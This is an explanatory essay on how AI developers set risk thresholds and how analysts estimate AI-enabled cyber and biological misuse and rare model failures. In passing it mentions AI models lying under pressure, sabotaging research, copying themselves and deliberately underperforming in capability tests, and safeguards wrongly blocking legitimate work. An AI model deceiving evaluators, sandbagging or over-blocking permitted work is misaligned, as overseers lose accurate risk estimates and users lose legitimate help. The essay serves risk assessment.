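| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | Significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological scenario; or making one possible that otherwise would not be | No release in the first case; an end to development in the second |
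| xAI (August 2025) | Too many answers to restricted questions, or too much dishonesty in tests | No specific safeguard tied to either threshold |

Most of these triggers are written descriptions rather than test scores. For example, a model must give novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to reach OpenAI's High level in biology. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's descriptions and particular tests. It also found that Meta had no control indicators to match its risk indicators. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each misuse threshold, but was still working out how to respond to the higher of its two levels for deceptive reasoning by a model.

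Some triggers contain numbers. AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. These figures measure the speed of research, and the companies do not say how likely a disaster would be at those speeds.

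The companies also set thresholds for different dangers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a threshold specific to cyberattacks, but Anthropic has none among its four. The companies' definitions of catastrophic risk also don't match the legal ones. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats, and covers California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly covers legal requirements, and OpenAI may define catastrophic risk differently in its voluntary framework.

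A company's safety commitments can depend on what its competitors do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

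Suppose a rival's safeguards stop only half of all groups, and the developer in the worked example lets the share its own safeguards stop fall from 90% to 70%. Its model would then contribute to 0.03 very costly attacks a year, three times the tolerance. A company with a fixed tolerance could not justify this by pointing to the rival's weaker safeguards.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's limits look more like the numbers an engineer could use. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company aims to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It tests this with an internal set of questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. For loss of control, xAI's limit is a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a published test of whether a model lies under pressure.

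These limits apply to a model's behaviour in a test. Two models that each answer 4% of restricted questions could both meet the limit, but one that can diagnose why an attempt to grow a pathogen failed is much more dangerous than one that repeats what is in a textbook. The limit also doesn't account for how many restricted questions people ask. At an answer rate of 4%, would-be attackers who ask 1,000 in a year get 40 answers, while 100,000 questions would get them 4,000.

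In SaferAI's terms, the answer rate is a control indicator without a risk indicator. A developer would need a lower rate for a more capable model, but xAI applies the same limit regardless of capability. The limit can also be too strict, because a model that answered every question would fail even if all its answers were wrong.

Even a model that lies in 49% of the tests meets the dishonesty limit, and xAI ties neither limit to a scenario that would explain why meeting it is safe enough. Whether a dishonest model could do serious damage also depends on its abilities and the systems it can reach. But xAI's figures are easier to check than words like "meaningful", because anyone who runs the same test can see whether a model is above or below the limit.

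### GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, came into use in the summer of 2026. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised in the framework to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it did not define that standard in advance.

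On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller ones. It designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September.

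OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protection against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

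The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but it is harder to judge whether the company did enough. Suppose a model without safeguards would enable one $500 million attack a year. Safeguards that stop 90% of attackers would reduce this to one every ten years, and safeguards that stop 99% would reduce it to one every 100 years. Under the framework, OpenAI could call either result sufficient. The company also decides when a Critical standard exists, and therefore when a halt can end.

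An independent critic had pointed to this gap the year before in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critic considered the 2025 framework clearly better than its predecessor, particularly because the new one covered misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that OpenAI generally did not state how much assurance its safeguards had to provide. In the critic's view, this left the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance.

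OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August and has since added checks that do not depend on a single threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

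### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased. Anthropic is one of these companies, and its published record shows several kinds of change.

The largest revision came in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Since the revision, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole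 industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. It also commits to delay, and to match its competitors, if there is strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk. It may still pause at other times.

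The explanation is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's commitment to delay weakest in a close race with careless competitors, when the total risk would probably be highest. The revised policy partly makes up for this with disclosure. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the policy sets no maximum for that risk.

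In 2024 Anthropic also turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which triggers further testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the next threshold, because the science was not mature enough to justify a precise figure.

The threshold for AI research has proved especially difficult. Until February 2026, one level of Anthropic's threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. That month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. It rewrote the threshold two weeks later. The current threshold is met if models could replace the company's entire research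 staff at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused the pace of progress to double.

This is a higher bar, though Anthropic now has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems. It published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 even though the old level had not been reached. In July it clarified that the new, higher threshold does not count AI help that only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen by half without AI, and AI restored it to its usual rate, the threshold would not be met.

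Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such revisions reflect better evidence or a greater willingness to take risks. In the worked example, new research might show that a model scoring 60% helps one group in 20, not one in ten. The developer could then lower its requirement from stopping 90% of groups to stopping 80%, and the estimated risk would still meet the original tolerance. If it made the same change without new research, it would be accepting twice the risk. The two changes would look the same to outsiders if the developer had not published its tolerance.

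### Thresholds that companies can measure

The companies prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test for capabilities but lack the data to estimate risk well. A company can establish that a model finds unknown software flaws even if it doesn't know how many criminals will use the model. A trigger set in advance also helps the company avoid building expensive safeguards too early or too late.

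A measurable threshold can still be set at the wrong level. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic admitted in its 2025 policy that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its own. Nobody can say whether such thresholds are strict enough without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's trouble with Opus 4.6 shows that the measurement itself can also depend partly on opinion.

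Both arguments seem right, and they support what Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to use a risk limit to guide where capability thresholds are set. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that developers cannot settle the acceptable balance of risks and benefits alone, and that the decision requires public debate.

If a regulator set the tolerance, companies would still need to publish the estimates that connect it to their tests. In the worked example, other specialists could then see that the whole requirement depends on the estimate that the model would help one group in ten, and could challenge it.

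## Estimating harm from misuse with scenario models

Analysts can use a scenario model to estimate how much an AI model with a given test score would help real criminals. They describe a particular kind of attack, identify quantities within it that specialists can estimate separately, and combine the estimates. The method suits deliberate misuse. Harm that an AI model causes without an attacker depends on how often the AI model fails, so estimating it requires different evidence.

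### The misuse equation

For one kind of attack,

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success.

The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that without AI, 100 criminal groups each attack two companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs $20 million. The expected harm is

100 × 2 × 5% × $20 million = $200 million a year.

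Now suppose that AI brings 20 more groups into the business, gives each group time for a third attack, and makes attacks more successful and slightly more damaging. The expected harm becomes

120 × 3 × 8% × $22 million = about $634 million a year.

No single factor has doubled, but the total has more than tripled because the increases multiply. On its own, the higher chance of success would have added $120 million, the extra attempts $100 million, the extra groups $40 million and the greater damage $20 million. These add up to $280 million, but the actual increase is $434 million, so analysts need a rule for dividing the rest among the factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

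| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 16% |
| Attempts by each | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $22 million | 1.1 | 8% |

The chance of success contributes most to the increase. Defenders should still start with whichever of the four factors is easiest to reduce, because halving any of them would halve the total.

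### Choosing the scenarios

SaferAI published three papers on scenario models in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues made the general case for them, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* set out a procedure, and Murray and colleagues applied the procedure to cyberattacks.

One equation can't cover all cyberattacks, because an amateur's phishing email has little in common with a government's sabotage of a power grid. SaferAI therefore defines each scenario by its attacker, target and method. It ranks attackers on a five-level scale, developed by the research institute RAND, that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios.

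The researchers removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates. They favoured attacks that had been common and attacks they expected AI to help with. Working with four cybersecurity experts, they reduced the list to nine.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing that diverts the payment of a company's invoice |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords; phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
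| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity network; sabotage of a much larger one |
| Top unit of a leading state | Stealing missile and aircraft designs |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so the researchers could see whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. They measured all harm in dollars for simplicity. A regulator whose limit refers to deaths would also need an estimate of how many people such attacks kill.

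### The baseline without AI

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm without AI, using reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years. For most of that period, criminals had not widely adopted AI. As late as May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the study.

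These data have large gaps because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Figures for the chance of success at each stage of an attack are particularly scarce.

To estimate that chance, the researchers split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". They generally included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. For ransomware against a small company, the baseline contains these estimates:

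| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in a web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain higher access rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Control the infected machines remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
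| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |

Each estimate assumes that the attackers have succeeded at the step before. Multiplying the most likely values gives

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 = about 8%.

The attackers still have to encrypt the victim's files and extort a payment. If every step had the lowest value in its range, the 8% would fall to 0.2%, and with the highest values it would rise to 47%. The eight estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction, but a single product of best guesses gives little indication of the uncertainty.

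An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test this process, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one person, and he might have missed subtler errors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a finished model may stay too close to its figures. Several experts could instead build models separately and reconcile them, but that would cost more.

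### Linking benchmark scores to each factor

The next task is to estimate how each factor changes when attackers use AI. SaferAI wanted a key risk indicator that anyone could measure again on a new model. It considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to mark the answers.

The two remaining benchmarks were Cybench, which contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the Cybench tasks by difficulty, using the time that the fastest human team had needed for each. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so a language model ranked its tasks by difficulty in several ways and a specialist checked a sample.

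They then chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to imagine that it was the hardest one a model could solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimated the value of a factor if criminals had full access to that model.

Suppose an expert thinks that attackers currently succeed in running malicious code half the time. The expert might raise this to 52% for a model that can solve only the easiest task, 60% for the middle one and 75% for the hardest. Analysts can estimate the values in between. Once they have a table of these values for every factor, they can estimate the risk from a new model using only its test scores, without consulting the experts again.

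This convenience depends on some rough assumptions. Models do not all solve tasks in the same order, so the hardest task a model can solve may not describe its ability well. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, which phishing depends on. Murray and colleagues assume that a model's technical ability gives some indication of its other abilities, and they regard the lack of suitable benchmarks as a limitation.

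### Questioning experts

No data directly link a score on Cybench to a criminal's chance of breaking into a company, so the estimates come from specialists. In a traditional Delphi survey, they revise their answers over several rounds without knowing who gave which estimate. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to the most senior or confident person.

SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts also talk to each other. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert first made estimates and wrote down their reasons alone. They then met in an online workshop, where people with strong forecasting records questioned them about their reasoning. Afterwards, each made final estimates alone.

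For each question, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they were that the true value was within the range. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. The ransomware scenario required 50 such answers in each round, because it had ten factors and five levels of ability. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since AI could not improve these much. Even so, one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The nine experts therefore estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies.

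Facilitators can test experts with questions whose answers the facilitators already know. An expert is well calibrated if about eight in ten of the ranges they give with 80% confidence contain the true answer. Research in other fields has generally found that experts are overconfident, giving ranges that miss the true answer too often. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises but weighted their answers equally.

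The accuracy of these nine experts is unknown because their questions have no established answers. Murray and colleagues could only check whether greater disagreement with the group went with wider ranges, as one would expect from people who take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. An expert with an unusual answer and a narrow range may be overconfident, or may know something the others don't.

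Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, seemingly without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

### Language models as estimators

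The other eight scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so SaferAI obtained them from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For each question, it analysed what solving the benchmark task would require, proposed an estimate, and looked for signs of overconfidence or excessive caution. A human specialist then checked all the results for implausible values.

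To test this shortcut, the researchers compared the model's estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies with those of the nine human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average and never differed by more than 15%. The model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

Close agreement on probabilities does not guarantee close agreement on total harm, because the equation also contains three other quantities. If the model's figure for each were half the human one, its estimate of total harm would be an eighth as large, even with identical probabilities. In some cases in the study, the human experts predicted an increase in risk more than ten times larger than the model's.

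Murray and colleagues think the model may systematically underestimate risk, but the comparison can't show whether the model or the humans were right. The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, possibly because the same model simulated all of them. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve the easier ones. The researchers consider the approach experimental but expect it to improve as language models become better forecasters.

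### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one uncertain quantity to another means that the probability of the second depends on the value of the first.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a criminal group has access to a capable AI model. If it does, it succeeds at each of two steps 80% of the time, and otherwise 20% of the time. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so an analyst who treated them as independent would put the chance of completing both at 25%. But access to the model makes both steps easier at once. The correct answer is

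0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%.

In a Bayesian network, arrows from "access to the model" to both steps represent their shared dependence on that access. In SaferAI's networks, the arrows start from the benchmark scores. When a company tests a new model, an analyst enters its scores and recalculates everything that depends on them.

The networks can also represent alternatives. If attackers can gain higher access rights with stolen passwords half the time, or through a software flaw 40% of the time, and can try both independently, they succeed with a probability of

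0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%.

To keep the number of questions manageable, SaferAI made each step depend only on the relevant benchmark score and on success at the previous step. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the networks can't represent an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that make later discovery more likely.

Monte Carlo sampling then shows how uncertain the result is. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, with values near the best guess coming up more often. It calculates and records the total harm, then repeats this thousands of times. Most draws combine some high values with some low ones, so the extremes of 0.2% and 47% in the ransomware example would almost never occur.

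For each draw, SaferAI takes all the values from one expert. An expert who thinks AI greatly helps attackers will probably give high estimates for many factors. If a draw mixed those estimates with a sceptic's, the two views would partly cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is.

The resulting range describes uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how harm varies by chance from year to year. Even if everyone agreed that ten attacks succeed in an average year, six might succeed in one year and 14 in the next. A regulator that limits the chance of a particularly bad year would have to add this variation.

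### What the cyber study found

The study defined current AI as AI at its October 2025 level. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of Cybench tasks, and a system using OpenAI's o3 model had completed 12.5% of BountyBench. Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimates were significantly higher still for a future model that could solve every task.

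AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors drove the increase across all scenarios, and the number of attempts by each attacker was never the most important. The results also did not clearly suggest that ransomware groups would move from small companies to large ones. For electricity networks, the number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

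In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation is that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is a side effect of how the language model expressed uncertainty. SaferAI calculates the average of an uncertain quantity as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6.

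Suppose the baseline estimate of damage has a best guess of $20 million and a range from $10 million to $200 million. The average is about $48 million. If the language model's estimate for attackers using AI has a best guess of $22 million but a range of only $15 million to $30 million, the average is about $22 million. The estimated harm falls by more than half, although the best guess has risen. Murray and colleagues found that the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, so the apparent reduction in risk is weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

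The uncertainty grew in almost every scenario as AI became more capable. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, a few very high values pulled the average increase above the middle half of the results. A regulator that used the average would estimate a much higher risk than one that used the median. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider comparisons more useful, such as comparing how much AI helps with each step of an attack to decide which steps deserve more defensive work.

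### A randomised trial in biology

An experiment can replace some of the guesswork. Researchers can give a random half of a group access to AI, have everyone attempt the same tasks, and compare the results. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices in a laboratory, using tasks with both peaceful and harmful applications. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, and had independent judges assess the results. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were brief.

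About four novices with AI (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

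A model that multiplies several steps makes this interval much wider. Suppose an attack requires three such tasks, and a novice without AI succeeds at each with a probability of 20%. The chance of completing all three is 0.8%. With AI, it would be

| Effect of AI on each task | Chance of success at each | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.74 | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| × 1.4 | 28% | 2.2% |
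| × 2.62 | 52.4% | 14.4% |

The highest result is 44 times the lowest. Monte Carlo sampling would not narrow the range much if the same unknown effect applied to all three tasks, because the errors would not cancel out. The top of the range seems doubtful, since participants with AI were no more likely to finish the whole sequence. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit.

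The trial also tested AI systems from mid-2025. Newer models may help novices more, and people may have become better at using them. A trial takes months, so developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear. Murray and colleagues add that some trials are infeasible, such as one measuring how much AI helps an elite state unit steal weapons designs. They use benchmarks partly because these let experts also estimate the effect of abilities that no model has yet.

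In the biology trial, however, leading models did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory, even though they already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Experts who infer real-world harm from a benchmark score may therefore overestimate it. SaferAI hopes to test its method by publishing predictions before the results of similar trials in cybersecurity are known.

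### Attacks outside the nine scenarios

A regulator usually wants to limit the total risk, and nine scenarios cover only part of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests estimating what share of the risk the scenarios represent and reducing the limit in proportion. If the scenarios accounted for 30% of all losses from cyberattacks, and the limit on total expected losses from AI were $1 billion a year, the modelled losses would have to stay below $300 million a year.

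That share would be another rough estimate, and historical losses can't show the share of attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading program. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they favoured familiar attacks, but say unfamiliar ones probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. They add that wholly unforeseen threats need a different method.

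The first part of the reply is reasonable for cybercrime, where familiar attacks cause large losses every year. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because a limit on accidents that kill thousands of people mainly concerns events with little or no history. The missing scenarios could therefore contain most of the relevant risk.

### Attackers who adapt

The misuse equation assumes that all attempts are alike, but Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn. If a phishing filter stops someone's first 100 messages, they may use what they learned from those failures to write the 101st. An analyst who took the 100 failures as proof of a reliable filter would underestimate the chance that a message eventually gets through.

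Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files, but increasingly relies on theft alone. Murray and colleagues say analysts will have to update their models constantly and retire some of them.

The factors can also influence each other. In the invented example, a success rate of 8% instead of 5% would make attacks more profitable and might attract 150 groups instead of 120. At the 8% rate, the extra groups would raise the expected harm from $634 million to $792 million. Experts may allow for this when they estimate the number of groups, but SaferAI's networks don't link that number to the chance of success.

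The SaferAI papers discuss a different approach by Rodriguez and colleagues, who estimate how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. Costs help explain why criminals make more attempts when attacks become easier. SaferAI prefers probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk and are easier to combine into a total, but it considers the two approaches complementary.

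### Benchmarks that models outgrow

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. A model that has just reached 100% and a far more capable successor would get the same score, so the method would assign them the same risk. SaferAI therefore requires benchmarks on which leading models still score well below the maximum.

Cybench was unlikely to meet that condition for long. The best scores rose from around 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% or more in autumn 2025. Astra, which OpenAI placed in its Critical cyber category in September 2026, would probably solve most or all of Cybench's competition tasks.

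SaferAI's experts estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task, so the method still produces a figure for newer models. But that figure is best read as a minimum, because it doesn't reflect abilities beyond the hardest task. Harder benchmarks would solve this temporarily, but the experts would have to link each new one to the factors, the slow and expensive work that the original table of estimates was supposed to avoid.

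Test results can also understate what a model can do because the testers did not try hard enough or the model deliberately performed badly. Such an error would lower the estimated risk in every scenario at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that if analysts included this possibility in their networks, it would dominate all other sources of uncertainty.

### Defenders, safeguards and very large losses

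AI can also help companies find flaws in their software and detect intruders. The study left out new defences of this kind, and including them could change its conclusion as well as the size of its estimate. In the invented example, if defenders' use of AI halved attackers' chance of success from 8% to 4%, the expected harm would be $317 million, still above the original $200 million. If it cut the chance to 2%, the expected harm would be $158 million, and AI would have made companies safer overall.

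Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that analysts could add defences to the models later. The first point is plausible for small companies with few security staff, but less so for large technology companies, which can use new models early. A regulator could reasonably use estimates that leave out new defences as a cautious starting point, as long as it does not present them as forecasts.

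The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so it estimates the risk before safeguards, not the residual risk. The researchers justify this by noting that determined users could still get around the safeguards of leading models. As safeguards improve, they suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that attackers gain access. If safeguards kept three in four attackers from using the model in the example, and the blocked attackers did as much harm as they would without AI, the added harm would fall from $434 million to about $108 million.

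The method is weakest on rare, very large losses. The $634 million in the example comes from about 29 successful attacks a year, costing an average of $22 million each. If the experts had only ordinary attacks in mind, and one successful attack in 1,000 spread out of control and cost $20 billion, such an attack would happen about once in 35 years. It would still add about $576 million to the expected annual harm, nearly doubling it. SaferAI acknowledges that experts find such extremes hard to judge intuitively and that its method probably underestimates them. It recommends modelling them separately. For a limit such as one $20 billion attack in 100 years, this separate estimate would matter more than the average annual harm.

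### Comparing estimates with events

The main argument for publishing such uncertain numbers is that other people can find the mistakes. For example, a ransomware specialist can dispute the number of attackers while accepting the rest. But Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to trust precise-looking numbers too much. Publishing the ranges along with the best guesses may reduce this problem.

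Events can also contradict a numerical estimate. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in ransomware losses and losses stayed the same, analysts would have good reason to re-examine its assumptions. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, security companies should be able to detect some of the larger effects it predicts, such as more frequent ransomware attacks by each group. Establishing the cause of a change would be harder, because AI models, criminals' methods and defences all change at the same time. Biological attacks are so rare that the absence of one can show only that the risk is not extremely high.

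## Estimating how often a model fails from tests and incidents

The misuse equation doesn't cover harm that an AI agent causes without an attacker, such as breaking into a computer system its developer never meant it to reach. Analysts can try to estimate that risk by counting failures in tests before release and incidents afterwards. Counting works well for common failures, but a limit on disasters concerns failures so rare that a developer may see none.

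### The rule of three

A developer who tests a model 300 times without a failure can't conclude that it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

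p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million tests if one of them fails.

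The rule also applies to hours of operation, and gives the 30 million hours that a driverless fleet would need to show a death rate below 10^-7 per hour. Aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour would require 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy running, or 340 years with 1,000 running at once.

### Why testing can't confirm very low failure rates in software

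Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10^-9. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

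Programmers normally fix the faults they find, but reaching the target this way can take too long to be practical. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear before those that cause rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. They also calculate that somebody with no earlier knowledge of a program who has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000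 without failure. For the same chance of a billion hours without failure, the program must first run for a billion hours without failure.

Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore describes a conservative approach in which engineers treat a program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free operation since then. This would be demanding for AI developers, who retrain their models frequently. A developer that had run 3 million tests without a failure and then retrained the model to correct an unrelated fault would have to start counting again from zero.

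According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintained their basic argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but stressed that they had never proposed one numerical ceiling for all software. The dependability engineers can demonstrate varies with the system and how much testing they can do. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of checking the software's answers had become more important.

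A large developer can run 3 million short queries on a language model, but no person can read all the answers, so another AI model usually judges them. If this judge misses one harmful answer in five at random, the developer needs only 25% more tests to compensate, but if it misses every harmful answer of a particular kind, more tests won't help. People would also have to check its false alarms, which would number 300 if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000.

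### Prior evidence, redundancy and proof

Engineers can claim a lower failure rate than their tests show if they have other evidence. One source is experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For somebody who began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed again is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

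After ten safe models, the probability that the next one is unsafe would be 1/12, or about 8%. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. The assumption is especially doubtful for frontier AI, because developers build new models to do things that earlier ones could not. For example, a good record with chatbots is weak evidence that an agent that can run commands on a company's servers will be safe.

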